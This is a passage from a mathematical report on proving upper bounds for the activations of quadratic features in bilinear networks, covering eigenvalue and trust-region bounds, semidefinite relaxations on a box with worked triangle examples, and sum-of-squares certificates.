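For example, let $f(x) = (x_1+1)(x_2+1)$ on the disc of radius $\sqrt2$, which is the RMSNorm sphere for a state with two entries, together with its interior. Here $Q$ has eigenvalues ½ and −½, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = 1$, so $t(\mu) = 1 + 2\mu + 1/(2\mu - 1)$. The minimum is at $\mu = 1$, where $t = 4$, and the certificate is

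$$4 - (x_1+1)(x_2+1) = (2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2) + \tfrac12\big[(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_1-1)^2 + (x_2-1)^2\big].$$

Both sides are zero at $(1,1)$, where the feature equals 4. Treating the appended 1 as a free third entry is a shortcut that gives a weaker bound. The product then has $w = (1,0,1)$ and $v = (0,1,1)$, with a top eigenvalue of 3/2. The extended input has squared length 3, so the bound is $\frac{3}{2} \cdot 3 = 4.5$.

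### Why the relaxation is exact

A quadratic with a positive eigenvalue is not concave, so a local search can stop at a maximum that is not global. The semidefinite program avoids this by replacing each input $x$ with the matrix $Z = (x,1)(x,1)^T$. Both $f(x)$ and $\|x\|^2$ are linear in the entries of $Z$, which is positive semidefinite, has a 1 in its bottom-right corner and has rank one. Dropping the rank condition makes the problem convex, but it also admits matrices that don't correspond to any input, so the optimum could exceed the true maximum.

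Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, give a proof that explains why it is not. Any matrix $Z$ with no negative eigenvalue is a sum of rank-one pieces $z_jz_j^T$, and there are many ways to choose the pieces. If one piece violates the ball constraint and another has room to spare, one can mix the two so that one of them meets the constraint exactly while their sum stays the same. Repeating this step leaves every piece satisfying the constraint. Write each piece as $z_j = (y_j, \tau_j)$. The constraint then reads $\|y_j\|^2 \le R^2\tau_j^2$, so $y_j/\tau_j$ is a real input inside the ball. The relaxed objective becomes

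$$\sum_j \tau_j^2\, f(y_j/\tau_j), \qquad \sum_j \tau_j^2 = 1.$$

This is a weighted average of activations on real inputs, and it cannot exceed the true maximum.

The mixing step can fix only one constraint at a time. Pólik and Terlaky give counterexamples in which the method fails with two quadratic constraints and with three, and they call the general extension to three or more "practically hopeless". If an auditor intersects the ball with another curved domain, the bound remains valid but may no longer be exact. Linear equations, such as LayerNorm's zero-sum condition, don't affect exactness because they only lower the ball's dimension.

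### Cost

Evaluating the closed formula for one product takes about $3d$ multiplications. Evaluating it for all the latents in an autoencoder of the size Dooms and Gauderis trained takes about 50 million, which a laptop performs in less than a second.

A general $Q$ requires an eigenvalue algorithm. The time for a full eigendecomposition grows as $d^3$. It takes well under a second on a laptop for $d = 512$, and $d = 4{,}096$ requires about 500 times as much arithmetic. When only the top eigenvalue matters, the *Lanczos method* is faster because it only requires multiplying $Q$ by a vector repeatedly. *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) gives its running time as about $N/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of nonzero entries in $Q$ and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

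However, the Lanczos method approaches $\lambda_1$ from below. It returns an input whose activation is probably within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, but this activation only proves a lower bound. To prove an upper bound, an auditor can choose a $t$ slightly above the estimate and attempt a Cholesky factorisation $tI - Q = LL^T$, where $L$ is triangular. A factorisation with a nonzero diagonal exists only if every eigenvalue of $tI - Q$ is positive, so finding one proves that $\lambda_1 < t$. Like a full eigendecomposition, this takes time proportional to $d^3$, but with a smaller constant. A strict proof needs a small extra margin for rounding errors.

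Linear terms add little computation. Hazan and Koren solve the trust-region problem through a short series of eigenvalue computations, with the same running time as Lanczos up to logarithmic factors. Adachi, Iwata and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the Trust-Region Subproblem by a Generalized Eigenvalue Problem*, need only one eigenvalue problem, involving a pair of matrices. *A comparison of eigenvalue-based algorithms and the generalized Lanczos trust-region algorithm* (2021) gives the size of these matrices as $2d$. General-purpose semidefinite solvers would also work, but Hazan and Koren consider them impractical for large problems.

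Much of this literature deals with the "hard case", in which $b$ is nearly perpendicular to the top eigenvectors and the best $\mu$ is almost equal to $\lambda_1$. Algorithms that search for the best input then have numerical difficulties. An auditor who wants only a bound can use a slightly larger $\mu$, which makes $t$ slightly higher.

### Eigenvectors in trained networks

Pearce and colleagues used the same eigendecomposition to interpret networks. None of their experiments computed a maximum, so the results are only indirectly relevant to bounds.

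They first trained small classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output, and they decomposed the matrix $Q$ for each digit's output direction. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept 10 eigenvectors per digit in a 300-dimensional model, and the model lost less than 1% of its accuracy.

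The eigenvalue bound is exact at any rank, but this low rank makes a feature easier to explain. It also helps with the proof that splits $Q$ into an understood part $K$ and a remainder. If $K$ keeps the $k$ eigenvalues largest in absolute value, the remainder changes the activation by at most $R^2|\lambda_{(k+1)}|$ anywhere on the sphere, where $\lambda_{(k+1)}$ is the largest eigenvalue left out, again in absolute value. This guarantee comes from the weights, unlike the 1% figure, which comes from test images. It may still be weak, because $R^2$ is in the hundreds for a typical language model, so even a small omitted eigenvalue can make the bound large.

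Low rank also makes a feature's maximum activation more extreme relative to its typical activation. On the RMSNorm sphere in 1,024 dimensions, a feature whose only nonzero eigenvalues are $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$ has a maximum about 512 times the standard deviation of its activation over random points. For a matrix of random entries, the ratio is about 45. The features that are easiest to interpret may therefore have sphere bounds that lie furthest above any activation seen in data.

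The clearest success in recovering meaning from weights came from a public challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023, to find the hidden rule by which a network labelled MNIST images. The rule labelled an image "true" if it was similar to one picture of a 1, or to that picture with light and dark swapped. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method does not apply to the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, the rest were close to zero, and the top eigenvector computed similarity to the hidden picture.

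Here the direction of highest activation matches the meaning of the feature. But the rule suits the method unusually well, because a single eigenvector computes a squared similarity, which stays the same when the sign flips and so also covers the swapped picture. Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer in advance. The network relied on its biases to set the threshold between "true" and "false", so finding its exact maximum would require the trust-region calculation.

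### Masks and perturbations

To make masks to add to images, Pearce and colleagues took ten leading positive eigenvectors and used a matrix pseudoinverse to compute a pattern that overlaps with one of them and is perpendicular to the other nine. They did not use the eigenvector itself because it overlaps with those belonging to other digits. Computing the mask requires no training and does not require running the network. They tested masks for the digit 3 on a network trained with random noise added to its inputs, which should make it harder to fool. The masks lowered accuracy considerably more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network misread more images as 3s.

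A mask that works is an attack, so it gives a lower bound on how far an output can move. The matching upper bound is a trust-region problem. Let $x_0$ be an image and let $Q$ belong to the difference between the outputs for a rival digit and for the correct one, with the embedding folded in. For a change $\delta$ of length at most $\rho$,

$$f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0) + 2(Qx_0)^T\delta + \delta^TQ\delta,$$

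which is a quadratic with linear and constant terms on a ball. If its maximum is negative for all nine rival digits, no change of that length can alter the classification. The test is exact for a network with one bilinear layer, apart from the fact that it allows pixel values outside their normal range. Pearce and colleagues did not run it.

### Language models

Pearce and colleagues measured how well a few eigenvectors predict the activation of an SAE feature in three bilinear transformer language models: a six-layer model trained on simple stories and two models, of 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. They examined a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model and counted only inputs on which the feature was active. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with a single eigenvector and exceeded 0.75 for most features with two.

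A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and it describes only the inputs in the sample. The result also depends on how the features were obtained. In the largest model, training an SAE for 16 times as long raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Dooms and colleagues found that five dimensions describe most latents in a bilinear autoencoder well when each latent is restricted during training to combining a few squared projections. Without that restriction, the latents were consistently high-rank.

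The "not-good" feature illustrates the missing step. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and the two eigenvectors together correlate at 0.66 with the feature's activation. If the layer's input has a squared length of 512, as it would after RMSNorm without gains, the feature's maximum over the sphere is about $0.62 \times 512 \approx 317$. The SAE keeps the 30 largest latents at each position and sets the others to zero, which cannot push an activation above a positive bound. Pearce and colleagues' correlations don't establish whether any text can produce an activation close to 317.

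### Reading the worst input

Of all inputs on the sphere of radius $R$, the top eigenvector scaled to that radius, $x = Rv_1$, activates the feature most, but it need not resemble any real input. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues think the feature stays accurate on real 4s because the leading negative eigenvector, which detects a horizontal line across the middle, cancels this response. This cancellation doesn't happen at $x = Rv_1$, because $v_1$ is perpendicular to every other eigenvector.

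An eigenvector also doesn't have to represent a single concept. Squaring removes the sign, so one eigenvector can detect two different patterns, one through its positive entries and one through its negative entries. Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 that combined 1s with different slants. They expect more mixing in language models, where each input contains only a few of the possible concepts. Requiring eigenvectors to be perpendicular adds to the problem, since the concepts a network uses need not be perpendicular.

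The worst input is also less stable than the bound. If a small change to the weights alters $Q$ by a matrix whose eigenvalues are at most $\eta$ in absolute value, $\lambda_1$ moves by at most $\eta$, but the top eigenvector can turn by as much as 90 degrees if the two largest eigenvalues differ by less than $\eta$. When these eigenvalues are nearly equal, every direction in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ comes close to the maximum, so an auditor looking for the cause of a high bound, such as a hidden trigger, should examine the whole plane.

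## Semidefinite bounds on a box and how loose they are

One eigenvalue gives the exact maximum of a quadratic feature on a sphere, however many products the feature contains, but no known efficient method finds the exact maximum on a box for every quadratic feature. Substituting $x = (1+y)/2$ turns the pixel box $[0,1]^n$ into $[-1,1]^n$ and adds only linear and constant terms, so it is enough to study the symmetric box.

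### Why the box makes the problem hard

In the *maximum-cut problem*, one divides the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The problem is NP-hard. To turn it into a feature, give each vertex a variable $x_i$ between −1 and 1 and let

$$f(x) = -\sum_{\text{edges } ij} x_i x_j.$$

Suppose every variable is 1 or −1, according to its vertex's group. An edge between the groups adds 1 to $f$ and an edge inside a group subtracts 1, so $f$ equals twice the number of cut edges minus the total number of edges. If the variables can take any value from −1 to 1, $f$ is still linear in each $x_i$ when the others are fixed, so $x_i$ can always be moved to −1 or 1 without lowering $f$. Some corner of the box therefore attains the maximum, and an exact method for boxes would solve maximum cut. A bilinear layer with one hidden unit per edge computes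 this $f$, so the architecture allows the hard cases. Trying every corner is feasible only for tiny inputs, since the box for a 28-by-28 image has about $10^{236}$ of them.

Proving an upper bound is also harder than disproving one, which takes only a single input that exceeds it. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, note that certifying an upper bound is co-NP-hard for a close relative of this problem. In the worst case, it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and nobody knows a general way to write short proofs of that.

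The difficulty comes from adding products together. For a feature that is a single product, the box is still easy. Write $a = w^Tx$ and $b = v^Tx$. For any $t > 0$,

$$ab = \tfrac14\big(ta + b/t\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big(ta - b/t\big)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac14\Big(\sum_i |t w_i + v_i/t|\Big)^2,$$

because $ta + b/t$ is a linear function of $x$ with coefficients $tw_i + v_i/t$. If the maximum is positive, the best $t$ gives it exactly. To see why, let $(a^*, b^*)$ be the two factors at the best input, both positive (if they are negative, use $-x$). The possible pairs $(a,b)$ form a convex set that touches the curve $ab = a^*b^*$ at this point, so the whole set lies on one side of the tangent line there, which means $b^*a + a^*b \le 2a^*b^*$. By symmetry the left side is also at least $-2a^*b^*$, and choosing $t^2 = b^*/a^*$ turns these inequalities into the bound $a^*b^*$. For example, $x_1^2 - x_2^2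 = (x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ has a maximum of 1 on the box. The formula gives 1 at $t = 1$, while multiplying the separate maxima of the two factors gives 4.

### The Shor relaxation

For sums of products, the standard approach is the semidefinite relaxation that Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, trace back to the mathematician Naum Shor. It uses the same idea as the relaxation for the ball. First, replace the input by the matrix $X = xx^T$, whose entries are the products $x_ix_j$. The feature becomes linear in $X$:

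$$x^TQx = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}X_{ij}.$$

The box becomes linear too, because $-1 \le x_i \le 1$ is the same condition as $x_i^2 \le 1$, or $X_{ii} \le 1$. A matrix has the form $xx^T$ exactly when it has no negative eigenvalue and its rank is at most one. The rank condition is the only one that isn't convex, and the relaxation drops it:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}X_{ij} \quad \text{subject to } X \succeq 0,\; X_{ii} \le 1,$$

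where $X \succeq 0$ means that $X$ has no negative eigenvalue. Every real input still corresponds to an allowed matrix, so the optimum of this semidefinite program (SDP) is at least the true maximum. For features with linear terms, $(x,1)(x,1)^T$ takes the place of $xx^T$, as on the ball.

This relaxation was exact on the ball because one can split any allowed matrix into rank-one pieces that each satisfy the single constraint. The splitting argument fails on the box, which has $n$ constraints.

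A matrix $X$ with no negative eigenvalue is a table of inner products, $X_{ij} = u_i^Tu_j$. The relaxation replaces each number $x_i$, which has size at most 1 on the box, with a vector $u_i$ of length at most 1. The extra freedom is that $u_i$ can point in any direction in a space of up to $n$ dimensions.

### The dual and its certificates

The dual of the relaxation looks for one weight $d_i \ge 0$ per variable. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these weights. The dual problem is

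$$\text{minimise } \sum_i d_i \quad \text{subject to } D - Q \succeq 0,$$

and any weights that satisfy the condition prove an upper bound, through the identity

$$\sum_i d_i - x^TQx = x^T(D-Q)x + \sum_i d_i(1 - x_i^2).$$

Inside the box both terms on the right are non-negative, so the feature never exceeds $\sum_i d_i$. The first term is again a sum of squares. *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* (Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a sum of squares multiplies each constraint. Here the multipliers are the constants $d_i$.

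If the solver's rounding errors leave $D - Q$ with a lowest eigenvalue of $-\varepsilon$, adding $\varepsilon$ to every weight makes the proof valid and raises the bound by only $n\varepsilon$.

If all the weights are equal, the smallest weight that works is $\lambda_1$, the largest eigenvalue of $Q$. This gives the familiar bound $n\lambda_1$, which is the exact maximum on the sphere of radius $\sqrt n$ through the corners of the box. Unequal weights can give a much tighter bound. The feature $10x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ has $\lambda_1 = 5$, so equal weights give 20, while the weights $(5, 5, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ give 11, the true maximum.

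### A worked example

Take the maximum-cut feature of a triangle,

$$f(x) = -(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3), \qquad -1 \le x_i \le 1.$$

*Interval arithmetic*, the crudest way to bound $f$, bounds each product by its own range and adds the results. Each product can be as low as −1, so the bound is 3. Reaching 3 would require every pair of variables to have opposite signs, which is impossible because at least two of any three signs agree. At the corners $f$ is therefore either 1 or −3. The true maximum is 1, for example at $(1, 1, -1)$.

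In the relaxation, the best matrix and the feature's own matrix are

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $X$ is allowed because none of its eigenvalues (0, 1.5 and 1.5) is negative, and it gives the feature the value $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$. Geometrically, $X$ describes three arrows in a plane at 120° to each other, so each arrow points partly away from the other two. Signs can't reproduce this arrangement, because at least two of any three signs must be the same.

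For the dual, set every weight to ½. Then every entry of $D - Q$ is ½, and the certificate is

$$1.5 - f(x) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{3}(1 - x_i^2).$$

Expanding the square verifies the certificate in one line. Since $X$ reaches 1.5 and the certificate rules out anything higher, the relaxation's optimum is exactly 1.5. This is 1.5 times the true maximum, a gap that higher-degree sums of squares can close.

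### When all eigenvalues are non-negative

If $Q$ has no negative eigenvalue, the feature is a sum of squares of linear functions, and the semidefinite bound is at most $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$ times the true maximum. Yurii Nesterov proved this in 1998. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the proof, which converts the relaxed solution $X$ into random corners of the box.

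One can take the diagonal entries of $X$ to be 1. Draw a Gaussian vector $\xi$ with covariance $X$ and let $x_i$ be the sign of $\xi_i$. A classical formula gives the average of $x_ix_j$ as $\tfrac2\pi \arcsin X_{ij}$, so the average activation is

$$\frac2\pi \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij} \arcsin X_{ij}.$$

The Taylor series of $\arcsin u - u$ has no negative coefficients, and the entrywise product of matrices with no negative eigenvalues also has none. The matrix with entries $\arcsin X_{ij} - X_{ij}$ therefore has no negative eigenvalues. Neither does $Q$, so replacing $\arcsin X_{ij}$ with $X_{ij}$ cannot increase the sum. The average activation is therefore at least $2/\pi$ times the semidefinite bound, and the activation at some corner is at least as large as the average.

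No smaller constant works for every such $Q$, but one does for features that are sums of few squares. When $Q$ has $k$ nonzero eigenvalues, the optimal $X$ has rank at most $k$, because its columns must lie in the null space of $D - Q$. *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (2021) gives a constant for each rank, such as 1.234 for rank two, 1.388 for rank four and 1.446 for rank six. An example from Gasnikov and colleagues shows that the rank-two value is the best possible. They spread $n$ unit vectors $u_i$ evenly over a half-circle and take $f(x) = \|\sum_i x_iu_i\|^2$, a sum of two squares. The relaxation gives $n^2/2$ and the true maximum is about $4n^2/\pi^2$, so the ratio approaches $\pi^2/8 \approx 1.234$.

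The guarantee also holds for pixels between 0 and 1. If we write the pixels as $\tfrac12(y + \mathbf 1)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector, the feature is $\tfrac14(y + \mathbf 1)^TQ(y + \mathbf 1)$. Replacing $\mathbf 1$ with $y_0\mathbf 1$, where $y_0$ is a new variable, gives a quadratic form in $n+1$ variables that also has no negative eigenvalues. If the corner with the highest activation has $y_0 = -1$, flipping every sign gives a corner with $y_0 = 1$ and the same activation.

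### Two separate inputs

Some features multiply two different inputs, $f(x,y) = x^TAy$. For example, an attention layer computes a score of this form from the states at two positions. If $x$ and $y$ range over separate boxes, the semidefinite relaxation's gap is at most *Grothendieck's constant*, whatever the size of $A$ or the signs of its entries. Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that such a constant exists. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* that his inequality is equivalent to a limit on this gap.

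The exact value is unknown. Heilman and colleagues proved that it lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 2026) gives a computer-assisted proof of a slightly lower upper limit, 1.77987164. Heilman and colleagues found certification much harder than search. Their search pointed to a value of about 1.779, but they could not certify the matrices behind that estimate and proved their lower limit with simpler ones.

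### When eigenvalues have both signs

For a general $Q$ the guarantee is much weaker. *Approximating Sparse Quadratic Programs* (2020) credits Nesterov with the first proof that the gap is at most of order $\log n$ when the variables are signs, and Gasnikov and colleagues note that the gap reaches this order for some matrices. *Semidefinite Relaxation Bounds for Indefinite Homogeneous Quadratic Optimization* cites a more general bound of order $\log m$ for any quadratic under $m$ constraints, each of which puts an upper limit on a non-negative quadratic form. A box consists of $n$ such constraints, so this bound also covers features that peak inside the box.

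A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. The average activation of a Gaussian vector with covariance $X$ equals the semidefinite bound, but some of the vector's entries fall outside the box. The largest of $n$ entries is typically no more than about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so shrinking the vector to fit divides the activation by about $2\ln n$. For 784 pixels, that factor is about 13, which is too large to be much use as a guarantee.

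Most network features belong to this weak case. A single product has one positive and one negative eigenvalue unless its two directions are parallel, and a sum of many products usually has several of each. The "not-good" feature, whose two outlying eigenvalues have opposite signs, is typical. The difference between two class outputs is another example, since subtraction flips the signs of one output's eigenvalues. The factor $\pi/2$ applies to features that an auditor or a training method has restricted to positive sums of squares.

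Adding a multiple of the identity to $Q$ doesn't avoid the problem. At the corners $\|x\|^2 = n$, so replacing $Q$ with $Q + sI$ only adds the constant $sn$ to every activation. A large enough $s$ removes all the negative eigenvalues, and the factor $\pi/2$ then holds, but for activations that include the added constant. In the triangle example, $s = 1$ is enough, and it changes the bound from 1.5 to 4.5 and the true maximum from 1 to 4. Their ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.125, but the bound is still 0.5 too high.

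The gap can be smaller when $Q$ has zero entries. The nonzero entries define a graph, with an edge between $i$ and $j$ whenever $Q_{ij} \neq 0$. If $\chi$ colours are enough to give neighbouring vertices different colours, the gap is at most of order $\log\chi$, according to *Approximating Sparse Quadratic Programs*. Two colours suffice when there are two separate inputs, which is consistent with Grothendieck's constant bound. Matrices from trained layers usually have no zero entries, so their graphs need $n$ colours and this result doesn't tighten the bound.

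Typical matrices seem to be far from the worst case. For a symmetric $Q$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, Heilman and colleagues quote a limiting maximum over corners of about $1.527\,n^{3/2}$. The largest eigenvalue is about $2\sqrt n$, so even equal weights prove a bound of about $2n^{3/2}$. The gap is therefore at most about 1.31, even though half the eigenvalues are negative. The matrices of trained features aren't random, so this figure is encouraging but doesn't predict the gap for any particular feature.

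### Whether a better efficient method could exist

For maximum cut, the relaxation's best-known guarantee concerns the number of cut edges rather than $f$. The true maximum is always at least 0.878 times the relaxed one. For the triangle, the true maximum is 2 and the relaxed one is 2.25. The July 2026 textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* still treats the optimality of 0.878 as dependent on the Unique Games Conjecture. Without the conjecture, researchers knew only that achieving a guarantee better than 16/17 was NP-hard.

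In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, including a version that the proof checker Lean has verified. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the release also included direct proofs that beating the optimal guarantee for maximum cut is NP-hard. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the formal theorem as a polynomial-time conversion of logical formulas into unique games, a family of constraint problems. Nearly all of a game's constraints can be satisfied if the original formula has a solution, and almost none if it doesn't.

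Gasnikov and colleagues list the optimality of $\pi/2$ as another consequence of the conjecture, so that result now holds. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method has a better worst-case factor than the Shor relaxation on either class of problem. An auditor can still get tighter bounds on particular features or with more computation.

### Measuring the gap for one feature

The worst-case factors are far from typical behaviour, so the gap is better measured feature by feature. An auditor can do this by using the random corners in Nesterov's proof as an algorithm. After solving the relaxation, the auditor factors $X$ into vectors $u_i$, draws a random Gaussian vector $g$, and sets $x_i$ to the sign of $u_i^Tg$. This gives an actual input, so the feature's activation on it is a lower bound $L$ on the true maximum. The auditor can then change one coordinate at a time for as long as the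 activation rises, repeat with new draws, and keep the best result. The true maximum lies between $L$ and the certified upper bound $U$, so the relaxation gap is at most $U/L$ when $L$ is positive.

In the triangle example, any line through the centre that avoids the three arrows leaves two on one side and one on the other, so every draw gives an activation of 1. After a single draw, we know the maximum activation is between 1 and 1.5.

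When $Q$ has no negative eigenvalue, a few draws are enough for a useful lower bound. Gasnikov and colleagues derive a formula that implies each draw has at least a 12% chance of reaching 0.587 of the semidefinite bound, so at least one of 36 draws reaches it with 99% probability. For other features the rounding has no comparable guarantee, and it can produce corners with negative activations. Each corner still gives a valid lower bound, but the gap between the lower and upper bounds may remain wide.

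Chen and colleagues report ranges of this kind for a different quantity, the fastest rate at which a small network's output can change. For a randomly generated network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, a stronger version of the relaxation proved an upper bound of 2.68 in about ten seconds, which is 1.44 times the 1.86 found by random sampling. A competing method based on linear programming proved a looser bound of 4.68. For a network with 40 inputs and two hidden layers, the relaxation's bound was 2.05 and sampling found 0.62, a ratio of 3.3. Random sampling is a weak way to search, so the relaxation may explain only part of each ratio. No comparable measurements appear to exist for interpretable features.

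### What a loose bound means for an auditor

Suppose an auditor considers activations above a threshold $\tau$ dangerous. If $\tau$ lies between $L$ and $U$, the audit is inconclusive. With $\tau = 1.2$, the triangle feature is safe because it never exceeds 1, but its bound of 1.5 cannot establish this, because the feature $1.5\,x_1x_2$ has the same bound and reaches it.

With two or three variables, a search distinguishes these cases immediately. With hundreds, a search that finds no value above $\tau$ is weak evidence that no such value exists. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure in network verification, where a relaxation that is too loose cannot certify a robust network.

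Because the worst-case factor is known, a high upper bound can sometimes prove that the true maximum is also high. If $Q$ has no negative eigenvalue and $U$ is greater than $1.571\,\tau$, then the true maximum must be greater than $\tau$, even if the auditor has not found an input that activates the feature this strongly. Only bounds between $\tau$ and $1.571\,\tau$ leave it unclear whether the maximum exceeds $\tau$. If $Q$ has two positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero, the upper end of this range falls to $1.234\,\tau$. For features with eigenvalues of both signs, the logarithmic factor makes the range so wide that a high bound is almost uninformative.

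If the solution $X$ has rank one, then $X = xx^T$ for an actual input $x$, the bound is exact, and the auditor can inspect $x$, as with the top eigenvector on a sphere. If the rank is higher, there may be no input that attains the bound. In the triangle example, the solution is three arrows at 120°, and no setting of the three variables matches them. No input drives the feature to the bound of 1.5, so the auditor has none to inspect.

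## Sum-of-squares proofs for higher-degree features and stacked layers

A bilinear layer computes polynomials of degree 2, and composing polynomials multiplies their degrees. A feature read after $L$ bilinear layers therefore has degree $2^L$ in the network's input. Attention raises the degree faster. In the bilinear attention layers of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, the product of two attention scores weights the value. Each score is quadratic in the layer's input and the value is linear, so the output has degree 5. An attention layer followed by a bilinear layer has degree 10, and six such pairs have degree $10^6$.

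Eigenvalues and the Shor relaxation handle only quadratics. Sums of squares can prove bounds on polynomials of any degree, but the proof grows so quickly that the method is practical only when the network has structure to exploit.

### Certificates with polynomial multipliers

The semidefinite certificates for a box added a sum of squares to constant multiples of the constraints $1 - x_i^2 \ge 0$. The general form allows the multipliers to be polynomials too. Describe the input domain by inequalities $g_j(x) \ge 0$ and equations $h_r(x) = 0$. A sum-of-squares (SOS) certificate that a feature $f$ never exceeds $t$ is an identity

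$$t - f(x) = \sigma_0(x) + \sum_j \sigma_j(x)\,g_j(x) + \sum_r \tau_r(x)\,h_r(x),$$

in which every $\sigma$ is a sum of squared polynomials and the $\tau_r$ are any polynomials. Inside the domain, the terms with $\sigma$ are non-negative and the terms with $\tau$ vanish, so $f(x) \le t$.

To search for such an identity, let $z(x)$ be the list of all monomials (products of variables, such as $x_1$ or $x_1x_2^2$) of degree at most $k$. A polynomial $\sigma$ of degree $2k$ is a sum of squares exactly when

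$$\sigma(x) = z(x)^T G\, z(x)$$

for some symmetric matrix $G$ with no negative eigenvalue, called a *Gram matrix*. The eigenvectors of $G$ supply the polynomials to square. Matching coefficients on the two sides of the certificate gives linear equations in the entries of the Gram matrices, so finding the smallest $t$ is a semidefinite program.

This requires a limit on the degree. At *relaxation order* $k$, every term on the right has degree at most $2k$. Raising $k$ never worsens the bound, and the sequence of programs for increasing $k$ is the *moment-SOS hierarchy*, which Jean Lasserre and Pablo Parrilo developed independently in the early 2000s. For a quadratic feature on a box, order 1 is the Shor relaxation. "Moment" comes from the dual programs, whose unknowns stand for the average of each monomial over a distribution of inputs.

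The bounds converge to the true maximum if the constraints satisfy the *Archimedean condition*, which means that a certificate of the same form proves $\|x\|^2 \le R^2$ for some $R$. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) attributes this guarantee to a theorem of Mihai Putinar. The box satisfies the condition because $n - \|x\|^2 = \sum_i (1 - x_i^2)$, and the sphere satisfies it trivially. The theorem doesn't give the order needed for a particular feature.

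### An exact bound for the triangle feature

The maximum-cut feature of a triangle, $f = -(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$, has a maximum of 1 on the box $[-1,1]^3$, but the Shor relaxation proves only 1.5. A certificate of degree 3 closes the gap:

$$1 - f = \tfrac12\big[(1+x_1)(1+x_2)(1+x_3) + (1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)\big].$$

When the brackets are expanded, the terms of odd degree cancel. Inside the box all six factors are non-negative, so $f$ never exceeds 1.

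This proof multiplies constraints by each other, whereas the standard hierarchy multiplies each constraint only by a sum of squares. The hierarchy leaves these products out because $m$ constraints have $2^m$ of them. Leaving them out can make the bound looser at a given degree. Polak (2026), in *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube*, quotes an identity for two variables between 0 and 1 that, after division by 8, becomes

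$$\tfrac18 - (-x_1x_2) = \tfrac12\big(x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac12 x_1(1 - x_1) + \tfrac12 x_2(1 - x_2).$$

This certificate proves that the feature $-x_1x_2$ is at most $\tfrac18$, and no certificate of the same form and degree gives a smaller upper bound. But multiplying the constraints $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \ge 0$ gives $x_1x_2 \ge 0$, so the feature is at most 0, which is its true maximum.

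For the triangle, an auditor can avoid the products by using the fact that $f$ is largest at a corner of the box. Replacing the inequalities with the equations $x_i^2 = 1$ doesn't change the maximum, and at every corner

$$1 - f = \tfrac14(1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)^2.$$

The right side has degree 4, so order 2 is exact. Its Gram matrix for the monomials $1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ has ¼ in every entry.

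The same trick works for any feature $f$ over the corners of an $n$-dimensional box. Let $t$ be the maximum of $f$ over the corners. Some polynomial $q$ of degree at most $n$ equals $\sqrt{t - f}$ at every corner, so $t - f = q^2$ on the corners and order $n$ is always exact. But after simplifying with $x_i^2 = 1$, the Gram matrix at that order has $2^n$ rows, as many as there are corners, so the method has no advantage over checking every corner. The practical question is how much a low order improves on the Shor bound.

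### How large the matrices become

At order $k$ with $n$ variables, the main Gram matrix has

$$\binom{n+k}{k}$$

rows, and $k$ must be at least half the feature's degree. The table gives the size of one copy of this matrix in double precision (8 bytes per number).

| Inputs | Order | Highest degree covered | Rows | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 800 bytes |
| 512 | 1 | 2 | 513 | 2.1 MB |
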